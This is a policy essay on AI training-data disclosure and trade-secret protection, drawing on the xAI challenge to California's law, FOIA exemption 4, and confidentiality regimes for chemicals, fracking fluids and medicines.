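# How much training-data disclosure oversight needs and how trade secrets can be protected

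## What training data is, what counts as a trade secret, and the levels of disclosure

Training data is the content a developer uses to set an AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. It includes the web pages and books used in the first large-scale training run and the much smaller collections that developers add later to shape the model's conduct. A model gets its knowledge, its gaps and many of its biases from this data, so an auditor will want to know what it contains. Developers often answer that this is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The European Union and California now still require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Much of the remaining dispute is about how detailed a summary can be before it reveals something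 a rival could use.

In December 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, sued to stop California's training-data disclosure law. It argued that details about its datasets are "highly valuable — and kept secret", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The details it wanted to protect were the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports. xAI predicted in its motion that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the suit continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint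 about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". "Training data" can mean anything from the name of a public dataset to a store of private conversations, and a secrecy claim that is good for one may be hopeless for the other.

### Stages of training and kinds of data

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of words. Most of this text comes from web crawls, in which software follows links from page to page and saves copies. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit's web archive that anyone can download. Developers also add public datasets, which researchers and companies post on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and data licensed from publishers, image libraries and online forums.

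Many developers then run a shorter phase, often called mid-training, on selected material such as mathematics, computer code and long documents. A growing share of this material is synthetic data, generated by another model. Next, in fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers and from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Paid workers write many of these examples, and user data, such as conversations with an earlier version of the model, can supply more. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer supplies the tasks and scoring rules, and the model produces most of the text itself.

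How secret training data is depends on the stage of training. Rivals can access most of the sources of pre-training data, but fine-tuning data often exists only inside the company.

Developers also decide how much weight to give each source, which is called the data mixture. OpenAI published the mixture for GPT-3 in 2020. Filtered web crawl made up about 82 percent of the text that OpenAI had collected but only 60 percent of what the model saw in training, because OpenAI repeated some sources more often than the rest, namely Wikipedia and a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI released no such figures for GPT-4, as Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out.

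### The legal tests for a trade secret

U.S. federal law defines a trade secret in section 1839 of title 18, *Definitions* (2021), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016. Almost any business or technical information can qualify, including formulas, methods, processes and compilations. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The 2016 amendment changed the test from what "the public" knew to what people who could profit from the information know, so a fact that every rival laboratory knows is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes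 California, divides the test into three steps: the information is actually secret, its owner protects it, and the secrecy gives it value.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets out the same three elements in Article 2. Secrecy again depends on what is known among people who normally deal with that kind of information. Information can be secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a dataset can be secret even if every fact in it is public. The preamble excludes trivial information and gives harm to the holder's ability to compete as one sign of commercial value.

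Neither law gives the holder a monopoly. Independent discovery is lawful, and reverse engineering generally is too. A rival that works out a developer's sources by studying the model's output has not stolen a trade secret, though it may have broken a contract.

### Five items under the two tests

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that developers' trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs". Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for openness, quotes and rejects this claim, and proposes that developers justify secrecy separately for each category of information. Both organisations have a stake in the outcome, but the category-by-category method follows from the definitions.

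The fact that a developer used a particular dataset may be secret even if the dataset itself is public, as Common Crawl is. Open Future concludes that datasets from public repositories are arguably not secret at all, but this overlooks the difference between a dataset and a developer's use of it. A rival might well pay to learn which obscure datasets a leading laboratory found worth keeping, though learning that it used one of the few collections everybody uses would be worth almost nothing. The name of an unannounced licensing partner is a better candidate for a trade secret than the name of a public dataset.

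It is harder to say whether a list of crawled websites is a trade secret. Each address is public, but both laws protect compilations, and a list of millions of sites is a compilation. However, website owners can see in their server logs which crawlers have visited, provided the crawlers identify themselves, and large sites such as Wikipedia are on every developer's list. The largest sites are therefore easy to guess, and a court might find that part of the list readily ascertainable. The many smaller sites probably are not, and neither is the record of which pages the developer kept after filtering.

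The data mixture has a stronger claim to trade-secret status than either. Outsiders cannot observe it directly. Finding a good mixture takes experiments, typically on many smaller models, and a competitor who had the figures could skip some of that work. The exact proportions probably pass both tests if the developer restricts access to them. A description such as "mostly web text, with some code and books" probably fails them because, as Open Future reasonably argues, a competitor gains little from high-level composition without further context.

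Filtering rules also differ in how likely they are to be trade secrets. Many developers clean their data with open-source software, which is not secret, but the thresholds, the order of the steps and any classifier the developer built itself may well be trade secrets. A rival would probably learn little from a statement that the developer removed personal data or duplicates, because the practice is so common.

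Among the raw files, private conversations with users, commissioned answers and unpublished synthetic data can be secret. A copy of a public web page is not, and a newspaper archive does not become secret because a developer paid for it. The full dataset, once cleaned and assembled, can be secret for the same reason as the list of websites. Some of the secrets in the files may belong to somebody else, such as a business customer whose documents the developer holds.

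For all five items, disclosing a description of secret material can be harmless even when disclosing the material itself would not be. Open Future argues that summaries of proprietary data are harmless because nobody can reconstruct the data from them. This argument is weaker when the description itself is the valuable part, as with an exact data mixture.

A developer may still have to disclose information that passes the test. The European Union's directive leaves in force any European or national rule that requires companies to reveal information, including trade secrets, to the public or to the authorities. In the United States, the Constitution complicates the matter, which is why xAI's suit relies on it.

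### Patents, copyright and confidential business information

A patent gives the inventor an exclusive right for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. A trade secret has no fixed term but ends once the information becomes public, which is why developers resist even a single disclosure. Copyright protects the expression in a text or image against copying, whether or not the work is secret. The copyright in training data mostly belongs to people other than the developer. A developer can therefore hold a trade secret in a collection whose individual items are copyrighted by thousands of authors, and the secrecy makes it harder for those authors to find out that their work is included.

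Confidential business information (CBI) is information given to a regulator that the law lets a company keep from the public. The category is broader than trade secrets and can include sales figures or a supplier's identity. CBI is the more practical category for AI oversight because it determines what happens to a developer's file once a government agency has it.

In the United States, anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, two federal appeals courts define trade secrets more narrowly under this exemption than section 1839 does. They require a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is directly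 related to production.

Two decisions in the guide involve a distinction like the one between a dataset's name and a data mixture. In 1996 a federal court in Washington held that the common names of inert ingredients in pesticides were not trade secrets, because the names did not disclose the formula. In 2016 a federal trial court in northern New York protected the quantity of menthol in each cigarette brand. Neither case concerned data, but a court looking for precedents on training data would find them closely analogous.

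Most disputes are about the wider category, for which the Supreme Court changed the rule in 2019. A newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments. Under a 1974 precedent, the usual way to show that such data were confidential was to prove that release would cause the company "substantial competitive harm". The Court found no basis for that requirement in the statute, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, warned that this would allow secrecy "whenever government and business wish it so". He would have kept a milder requirement of genuine harm to the owner's economic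 or business interests.

The ruling helps developers, since a company that restricts access to its data mixture and makes staff sign confidentiality agreements has most of the evidence it needs to show that the mixture is confidential. But the Court did not decide whether the government must also have assured the company that it would keep the information private. Several lower courts have since held that a company cannot claim confidentiality when the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the information. A federal AI regulator could prevent many disputes by listing in advance what it intends to release.

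Harm is also relevant again because an agency must now foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before it withholds anything. According to the Department of Justice, the federal appeals court in New York looks for commercial or financial harm to the company, while a trial court in northern California has held that loss of privacy is enough.

The information must first be commercial. In the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), reporters asked for federal contractors' reports on the race and ethnicity of their workforces. The court ordered the release because workforce composition is not "commercial" information, as the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025) explains. Figures on the workers who label a developer's data look more like those reports than like a secret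 formula.

Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold information. Officials fear the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute in section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021). An official who reveals protected business information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and removal from office. Before *Argus Leader*, the federal appeals court in Washington treated the act as covering everything within exemption 4, so agencies had to withhold whatever the exemption covered. It is uncertain whether the two still have the same scope, because only the exemption has expanded.

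### Five levels of disclosure

So far "disclosure" has meant anything from a sentence on a website to a copy of every file. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort disclosure into five levels by what the developer hands over. The first two levels are documentation, which describes the data and how the developer obtained it. The other three give some form of access to the data.

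| Level | What the recipient gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | A description of the content and its preparation | Size, types of source, use of synthetic data, presence of personal or copyrighted material, filtering steps |
| Supply-chain information | A description of how the developer obtained the data | Time and method of collection, consent, licences, vendors, pay of data workers |
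| Membership query | A yes or no for a given document | Whether one novel or one code repository is in the training data |
| Sample access | Part of the data, or the means of generating it | A random sample, the public portion, the prompts behind synthetic data |
| Full access | The whole dataset for one or more parts of development | Every file from pre-training or from testing |

The levels of disclosure only partly build on each other. Full access answers any membership query and provides most of the dataset information, but it doesn't cover the supply chain. Someone with every file still could not tell whether the people in the data had consented or what the annotators were paid. A higher level also doesn't always harm the developer more. A rough statement of sources and an exact data mixture are both dataset information, but only the exact mixture is likely to be a trade secret. Confirming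 that a single novel was in the training data may be of no use to a competitor, but it could lead the novelist to sue.

Membership queries also don't always have a clear yes-or-no answer. The training data may contain a long quotation from a book, a translation, or a copy full of typing errors, and somebody has to decide which of these count. Simple tests look for matching strings of words. But Shen and colleagues note that a model can assemble a text from fragments even when the training data contains none of the text's original word strings. A developer could therefore truthfully report no match for a text that its model can reproduce.

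Outsiders can't easily check a developer's documentation of its training data. A model may have memorised a document without ever repeating it, so failing to extract the text is weak evidence that the document wasn't used. Even a checker with access to the data has to establish that the developer really trained on it and left nothing out. Showing that nothing was left out is much harder, because the checker has to know what missing data to look for.

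### Who receives the information

A disclosure proposal has to address who receives the information as well as how much is disclosed, because a fact that is safe with one recipient can be ruinous with another. Publication is the extreme case, since it reaches everyone, including competitors, and permanently ends any trade secret in what is published. The public also makes limited use of detailed disclosures. Shen and colleagues compare full data disclosures to the fifty different forms in an American home loan, which overwhelm borrowers. They would rather equip journalists, academics and nonprofits to interpret the information for others.

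Rightsholders, such as authors and publishers, have the narrower question of whether their work is in the training data, which a membership query can often answer. Some have obtained more access by suing. An American district court, for example, has allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use. People whose personal information may be in the data are in much the same position, but they usually can't afford to sue.

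Companies that build products on a model need to know whether its training data suits their purpose and whether it could cause them legal problems. Suppliers of AI systems that European law classes as high-risk must give these customers some information about the datasets. A contract can require customers to keep this information confidential, but they may later build a rival model.

Regulators can receive far more information without destroying the trade secret, because the law requires them to keep it confidential. The Trade Secrets Act imposes this duty on US federal officials, and the European Union's directive preserves the confidentiality duties of public authorities. But regulators' capacity is limited, and Shen and colleagues doubt that the agencies now responsible for privacy and consumer protection have the AI expertise to investigate a misleading disclosure.

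Auditors may have that expertise, but they depend on others for access. When the developer hires them, a contract sets what they may see and report. When a statute orders the audit, European law treats their acquisition of a trade secret as lawful, subject to any attached confidentiality duties. In either case, the developer can show an auditor its exact data mixture and still have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer with trade secrets to protect therefore has reason to ask for a confidentiality agreement, but little reason to refuse the auditor altogether.

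## Chemicals: secrecy claims that must be justified and that expire

Chemical makers keep their molecules secret, much as AI developers do with their data mixtures. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 governs how such secrets are handled after companies report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For the act's first forty years, companies in practice decided what was confidential. In 2016 Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules in section 14 of the act. Companies must now justify many of their confidentiality claims when they make them, and again after ten years to keep the information secret.

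### Before the reform

*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the old rules worked. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. This premanufacture notice covered the chemical's identity, production process, expected volume and uses, along with any test results the company had. About 95 percent of these notices contained information the company claimed was confidential, and EPA generally had to honour the claim unless it mounted a challenge. EPA received roughly 1,500 new-chemical submissions a year and challenged about 14 confidentiality claims a year.

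Companies withdrew nearly all the claims EPA challenged. EPA had chosen claims it already suspected, so the typical claim was probably better founded than these. Still, some companies had evidently claimed secrecy that they weren't prepared to defend. A 1992 EPA study had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. Companies could make claims with almost no effort, but EPA didn't have the staff time to check them.

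*Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* cites an assessment in which 90 percent of the confidentiality claims in premanufacture notices hid the chemical's identity. This secrecy mattered more because the law didn't require companies to test new chemicals. EPA estimated a new chemical's toxicity by comparing it with similar, tested ones, and outsiders who didn't know the chemical's identity couldn't repeat even that estimate.

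EPA also couldn't share confidential information with state governments. In a study that chemical companies agreed to support, Illinois regulators saw some of it. According to GAO, the regulators found the toxicity information useful for deciding which substances to include in emergency plans, and also discovered companies that had reported to EPA but apparently not to the state.

As a remedy, EPA proposed in 1994 that companies substantiate many claims when they made them, and that claims lapse unless renewed. Industry strongly opposed the proposal and EPA never finalised it, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*. By 2005, however, industry representatives told GAO that they did not object in principle to renewing claims after five years or more, since many secrets lose their value by then. Congress adopted both early substantiation and expiry in 2016.

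### A new chemical with a secret identity

Suppose a company invents an ingredient that stops pipelines from rusting and wants to keep its molecular structure secret. Under section 14, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*, the company must claim confidentiality when it submits the premanufacture notice. It must state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the structure secret and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis for believing that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position and that nobody could readily discover the structure by reverse engineering. A company official must certify that all this is true. Section 14 contains the kind of harm test that *Argus Leader* removed from the Freedom of Information Act.

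The company must also supply a generic name that EPA can publish, describing the structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the secret part. For example, one corrosion inhibitor contains 1-benzylquinolinium chloride. That name is public, but if it were secret, the generic name might be "arylalkyl quinolinium halide". A toxicologist could tell from this what family the molecule belongs to, while a rival would still have to guess one of the attached groups and the type of salt.

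At this stage the company doesn't have to substantiate its claim that the chemical's identity is secret, and EPA doesn't have to review the claim. Both duties begin once the company offers the chemical for sale. The company must then answer questions in the Code of Federal Regulations, beginning with a specific explanation of the competitive harm disclosure would cause. EPA has 90 days to approve or deny the claim. It must review every secrecy claim for the identity of a chemical on the market, and a representative sample of at least 25 percent of the other claims that need substantiation.

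If EPA misses the deadline, the claim stays in force. If EPA denies the claim, it gives written reasons and ordinarily waits 30 days before publishing the information. The company can sue during that time, and EPA generally has to keep the information secret until the court rules.

If EPA approves the claim, it assigns the ingredient a unique identifier, separate from its real and generic names. EPA attaches the identifier to all the public information it holds on the ingredient, so a reader can connect a toxicity study with a later report without learning what the substance is. When the secrecy ends, EPA links the identifier to the real name, so readers can tell which substance the earlier documents describe.

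The company's health and safety studies get much less protection. If the company has tested the ingredient on fish, EPA can publish the results, except for anything that reveals a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the chemical's name is part of the study. The name matters because someone who reads that an unnamed substance kills fish can't test a river for it. Before the reform, EPA held that the law required it to disclose the names in most studies. Duvall and Franz (2012), a private lawyer and an official of the American Chemistry Council, called this view flawed and contrary to the act's text and history. The 2016 wording includes molecular structures among the things EPA may not release, but only if they disclose a process or a mixture's proportions, so both sides can cite it.

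Some people can obtain the name while it is still secret. If a tanker carrying the ingredient overturns, a firefighter, paramedic or poison-centre worker who reasonably suspects an emergency can get the name on request and do any paperwork afterwards. A doctor treating a worker's persistent rash must first submit a written statement of need and sign a confidentiality agreement. A state government can obtain the name to administer or enforce a law if it protects the information about as carefully as EPA does. Anyone who obtains the name this way and knowingly leaks it faces a fine or up to a year in prison, although medical staff may tell their patients.

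EPA must also disclose the identity if it finds that disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It may not weigh the cost to the company when deciding this. If EPA bans the ingredient, the law presumes that the secrecy ends.

An approved claim lasts ten years. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before the claim expires, and the company has until 30 days before expiry to request another ten years and explain why it still needs them. A company can extend a claim any number of times. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains that the agency reviews every extension request, though it does not review every original claim, and that each secret chemical identity has a single expiry date, set by the first approved claim. A second company that starts making the same chemical in year eight therefore has two years of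 protection before someone must request an extension.

Several kinds of information are exempt from most of these requirements. Manufacturing processes, sales information, the names of suppliers and customers, the percentages in a mixture, specific uses and exact production volumes need a claim but no substantiation. EPA doesn't routinely review these claims, and they don't expire. EPA may publish general descriptions of a process, and production volumes as totals or ranges.

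### What the reviews have found

EPA received 25,027 cases subject to review between June 2016 and 1 April 2025, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It reached final decisions in 10,693 of them, approving all the reviewable claims in 61 percent, denying them all in 28 percent, and approving some and denying others in 11 percent. That is about 480 full or partial denials a year, compared with 14 challenges a year under the old rules. Some denials presumably reflect missing paperwork, because the law protects information only if the company has followed the procedure. Even so, companies failed to support at least some of their secrecy claims in nearly two out of five decided cases, although they knew that EPA might check.

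EPA screened another 4,006 cases and found all their claims exempt from review, and companies withdrew their claims in 573. EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review, which is impossible given its own total. Subtracting the finished cases from that total leaves about 7,500 under review. If these arrived at a steady rate, many must be well past the 90-day deadline.

EPA has had even more trouble with identity claims for chemicals already on the market before the reform. It had five years, until February 2024, to review claims for more than 4,805 substances. In *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Review of CBI Claims* (2025), EPA extended the deadline for the second time, to February 2026, and blamed the volume of claims, a lack of money and staff, a court decision and faulty computer systems. Some submitted files were so large that they halted the reviews for about nine months. Missed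 deadlines favour secrecy, which benefits companies with weak claims.

The first ten-year terms ended on 22 June 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that claims have begun to expire. Boucher (2026), in *EPA Prepares For TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns And Litigation*, expected the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. Companies worried that notices would go to employees who had left, and some wanted to renew claims once per chemical instead of once per submission. A company that forgets to apply for renewal can lose its protection without further notice. If EPA fails to send the first notice or to finish a review on time, the information stays secret.

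Boucher also describes a dispute about disclosure to a much smaller audience. In a lawsuit by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, a federal court ordered EPA to produce about 84 complete premanufacture notices by 23 March 2026, under a protective order restricting who could see them. EPA missed the deadline and asked for a delay. Arkema, a chemical company whose notices were among the 84, sued to stop the disclosure, partly on the ground that the order didn't protect its secrets well enough. Both cases were still pending when Boucher wrote. AI developers could likewise object that inspection in a secure room doesn't protect their secrets well enough.

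### Hazards without names, and ranges without exact figures

In American workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Hazard Communication Standard lets a manufacturer leave a secret ingredient's identity, but not its hazards, off the safety data sheet that accompanies a product. The manufacturer must state on the sheet that it has withheld the identity, and must still describe the ingredient's properties and effects, so a worker learns, for example, that it burns skin and requires gloves. In an emergency, the manufacturer must immediately give the identity to a treating doctor or nurse. In other cases, health professionals and workers can request it in writing if they explain why they need it and agree to keep it confidential.

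The manufacturer can also withhold an exact concentration, but since a 2024 amendment it has had to give a prescribed range instead, such as 1 to 5 percent or 10 to 30 percent. A worker can usually judge the danger from the range, while a competitor trying to copy the product would still have to find the right proportion by experiment.

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, uses much wider ranges for production volumes. Companies must register substances if they make or import at least one tonne of them a year. The European Chemicals Agency normally publishes a tonnage band, such as 100 to 1,000 tonnes, and keeps the exact figure confidential. A company that wants to hide even the band has to justify this to the agency. Under REACH, companies can also keep details such as complete mixture compositions, proprietary formulations and manufacturing processes confidential, according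 to *Toward Product Safety and Circularity*.

Even a band that spans a factor of ten separates a speciality chemical from a bulk commodity that may be found in every river. The band reveals more when a company moves from one band to the next, because rivals then know roughly what the volume was at that moment. The European Union also uses size bands in its template for summaries of training data.

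### Ingredients without the products they belong to

Hydraulic fracturing offers a test of whether companies disclose more when the reporting form is cleverly designed. Oil and gas companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to crack it open. In many states they have to report the chemicals to FracFocus, an online registry that two organisations of state officials and industry members set up in 2011. The traditional form lists each commercial product, such as a friction reducer, with its ingredients, which can help a competitor copy the product. In the alternative, called the systems approach, the company lists the products and all the ingredients separately, without saying which ingredients belong to which product.

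*Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) analysed 96,449 forms from March 2011 to April 2015. Companies withheld more and more information after 2013, and differences between state laws seemed to have no effect. But the withholding rate was about a quarter as high when companies listed ingredients without linking them to products. The paper recommended such lists, provided that states could still demand the ingredients of a particular product.

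Few companies had used unlinked lists at that point, however, and those that did had chosen to. Companies that volunteer for a more open format may simply have less to hide. FracFocus made the format the default in 2016, which allowed Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, to see what happened when many more companies used it. They counted the forms that withheld at least one ingredient:

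| Period | Unlinked lists | Traditional forms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, when companies had to opt in | 56% | 91% |
| July to September 2016 | 76% | 93% |
| October to December 2018 | 88% | 85% |

The advantage had disappeared within three years. Trickey and colleagues concluded that the new format had not reduced withholding. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that, across the whole registry, the share of disclosures with at least one trade-secret entry rose from 79.3 percent in 2014 to 87.5 percent in 2022.

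The two studies of the format measured different things, though. Trickey and colleagues gave a form with one missing ingredient the same score as a form with twenty, and the average form in their data had about 35 entries. Konschnik and Dayalu's overall withholding rate, 16.5 percent for 2013 to April 2015 as reported in Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, seems to be a share of entries, not forms. The format looks better when measured by mass. *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Disclosure Policy and Data Analysis* found that in 2019 the ingredients withheld from unlinked lists averaged 0.044 percent of the fluid's mass, against 0.132 percent for traditional forms. Breaking the link to products therefore probably reduces how much companies withhold, but it rarely produces a complete list. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for one dangerous ingredient, which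 can be present in tiny amounts.

Fear of copying may not have been the only obstacle to disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly found that operators and suppliers often lacked specific information about the chemicals they used. Its *House Bill 22-1348* (2022) therefore also requires manufacturers to disclose, and has a state commission gather the information so that it can separate the chemicals from the product names. Galatas's *Oil and gas companies fail to disclose toxic chemicals* describes a report that found 65 percent of operators had not disclosed their chemicals by May 2025.

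### Applying the same rules to data sources

Suppose an AI developer had to publish a list of its data sources under rules like those in section 14, and wanted to withhold the name of a licensed archive of medical forum messages. A company official would have to certify that the name was secret and that disclosing it would probably harm the company's competitive position. Fear of a copyright suit wouldn't qualify, since it has nothing to do with competitors, and that exclusion alone might eliminate many claims.

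The developer would publish a generic name, such as "English-language health forum messages, 2009–2022, under licence". This protects the source only if several forums fit the description. A permanent identifier would also be useful, because developers reuse datasets across models. If an auditor found that the dataset was full of bad medical advice, the identifier could link that finding to later models trained on it without revealing the source's name.

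A regulator could do this for a few hundred named sources but not for every address in a web crawl, since the EPA needed years of extra time for about 4,800 chemicals. Claims about crawled websites would have to cover whole categories, or the regulator would have to check only a sample of them.

A literal copy of section 14 would also make AI developers justify keeping the names of their datasets secret, but let them withhold the most valuable details forever without giving reasons. Section 14 exempts the percentages in a mixture, a supplier's name and a manufacturing process from substantiation and expiry, and these are the closest equivalents of a data mixture, a data vendor and a filtering method. A legislature that wanted developers to justify withholding those details would have to say so. As a compromise, developers could disclose the data mixture in ranges like those for concentrations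 on safety data sheets, for instance that code made up 10 to 30 percent of the training data.

Ten years is also a long time in AI. The GPT-3 training mixture from 2020 would be of little use to a competitor now. A term of two or three years would probably cover most of the period in which a mixture has commercial value, although continued use of an unusual dataset could justify an extension.

An unlinked list would name all of a developer's sources without saying which model or stage of training used them. This would make it harder for both rivals and auditors to work out how a model was trained. Auditors need that information because a collection of violent stories means something different in pre-training than it does among the examples of good answers used for fine-tuning. Konschnik and Dayalu's condition would therefore matter here too, since a regulator would need the power to demand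 the linked version. Colorado's experience also suggests putting some of the duty on data vendors, because a developer that buys a finished dataset may not know where all of it came from.

The rules giving states, doctors and emergency crews access to confidential information are easier to apply to training data. A hospital regulator investigating dangerous advice from a chatbot could file a statement of need, agree to confidentiality and learn which medical sources the developer had used. Criminal penalties for leaks would give the developer some reassurance.

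The rules on hazards are much harder to apply to training data. A laboratory can test a chemical for toxicity without knowing who makes it or what it is for, and the result holds for anyone who swallows the same dose. Most datasets have no comparable property, because a text's effect on a model depends on the rest of the data, how often the developer repeats the text, and the training that follows. A collection of racist posts may teach a model to produce abuse or, with suitable labels, to recognise and refuse it. To measure the effect of one dataset, a tester would usually have to train models with and without it, and the result might not hold for a larger model or a different mix of data.

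Some data does have hazards that a tester can find by inspecting it. Images of child abuse are illegal in any dataset, private medical records are always sensitive, and instructions for making a pathogen more contagious are always worth noticing. A law could deny secrecy to the results of searches for such material, as section 14 largely does for health and safety studies. Advance notice would matter here too, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. For bias and most other faults, though, a developer couldn't offer a hazard statement in exchange for keeping the dataset's name secret, because nobody could write one without studying the data together with the model.

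## Medicines: the regulator sees the full file and the public sees a redacted part

American law has never required chemical companies to test every new substance, but a drug company can't sell a new medicine until it persuades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. The FDA therefore gets a much fuller file than the EPA does, including the medicine's recipe. Disputes over secrecy in medicine are mostly about who else may read the file.

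### What FDA receives and what it publishes

An application for a new drug describes the ingredients, the exact formula, the manufacturing process and the checks on each batch. It also covers animal studies, how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and clinical trials in people. For each main trial, the company submits a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages. The report contains the protocol (the plan the researchers wrote beforehand), the statistical methods and the results. The company also submits tables of data on individual patients. For patients who died or who left a trial because of a side effect, it must include the original case report forms, on which doctors recorded what happened at each visit. FDA can ask for the other patients' forms.

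The company also writes a summary of the whole application, about as detailed as a medical journal article. FDA may use this summary when it explains an approval to the public, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

FDA publishes almost nothing about a drug application until it approves the drug. Under section 314.430 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it releases no data from a pending application, although it may summarise some of the safety and effectiveness results when the public needs them, for example before an open meeting of its outside advisers. It also won't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already done so. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), a set of proposals from the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), cites a study that found companies had themselves disclosed 97.6 percent of such information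 in 2016, mostly within a week of applying.

After approval, FDA posts the drug's label and the reviews by its own doctors, statisticians and chemists, with some passages blacked out. The reviews describe and assess each trial. Manufacturing methods, quality-control procedures, sales figures and the quantities in the formula stay secret. For example, a tablet's label may list magnesium stearate as an ingredient, but not the amount.

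FDA doesn't routinely publish the clinical study reports either, even after approval. CSPI wants it to, but says this may require a change in the law. The obstacle is how the Department of Justice interprets exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. If an agency doesn't warn a company at submission that it will publish a document, the department treats the silence as an implied promise of confidentiality. CSPI points out that FDA could give this warning, at least for material that isn't a trade secret, but doesn't.

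When a company has given up on a drug application, the law requires the FDA to release the safety and effectiveness data to anyone who asks. But the company can prevent this by saying it is still working on the drug.

### Drug master files, and whether a data vendor could have one

Drug companies buy many of their ingredients. The FDA needs to know how the supplier makes an active ingredient because a different solvent, for instance, can leave a toxic residue. The supplier may not want to tell the drug company, which could then make the ingredient itself or take the method to a cheaper factory.

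A drug master file avoids this problem. The supplier sends its secrets directly to FDA, and the drug company relies on them without seeing them, which the Code of Federal Regulations expressly allows. The supplier then writes a letter of authorization, which FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* defines as written permission for FDA to consult the file in support of someone else's application. FDA can't open the file without that letter, according to slides by Johnson (2026), a supervisor at the agency. The supplier must also keep a list of everyone it has authorised. It can limit a customer's permission to particular products, according to FindLaw's *Drug master files* (2025).

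No law requires a supplier to submit a drug master file, and FDA ordinarily doesn't approve one on its own. Its reviewers read the file when an application depends on it. If they find a fault, they tell the supplier what is wrong but tell the drug company only that the file has a deficiency. One file can support applications from dozens of customers. According to FDA, master files cover active ingredients and other materials such as packaging, colourings and flavours.

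A company that sells training data is in much the same position as the ingredient supplier. The developer receives the finished dataset but may not know which websites the vendor copied, which model generated the synthetic examples, or how the vendor recruited and paid its annotators. Even full access to the dataset wouldn't reveal those details, but the vendor could give them to a regulator and let each customer refer to the file. The regulator would then need to examine a popular dataset only once.

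The arrangement requires suppliers to have a reason to file and reviewers to have a standard for judging the file, and AI oversight mostly lacks both. Drug suppliers cooperate because their customers can't get approval otherwise. Data vendors would need a comparable reason, such as a rule that developers may use only documented data. Chemists can specify how pure an ingredient must be and test a batch, but nobody has an equivalent specification for a million examples of good answers.

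Keeping the customer ignorant is also dangerous, because a developer that doesn't know its vendor scraped private medical forums can't decide to leave that data out. European medicines regulators handle a similar problem by splitting the supplier's master file in two. The supplier must show the drug company the open part, which has enough information for the company to take responsibility for the product, and only the regulator sees the restricted part. For training data, the open part could cover the types of source, the legal basis for using them and known faults, and the restricted part could hold the vendor's source list and exact prompts.

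### Policy 0070

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, publishes much of what FDA withholds. Under its Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, it posts clinical study reports, the company's overviews and summaries, protocols, blank sample case report forms and statistical methods. The policy also provides for the release of data on individual patients, but Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* reports that this is unlikely to start soon.

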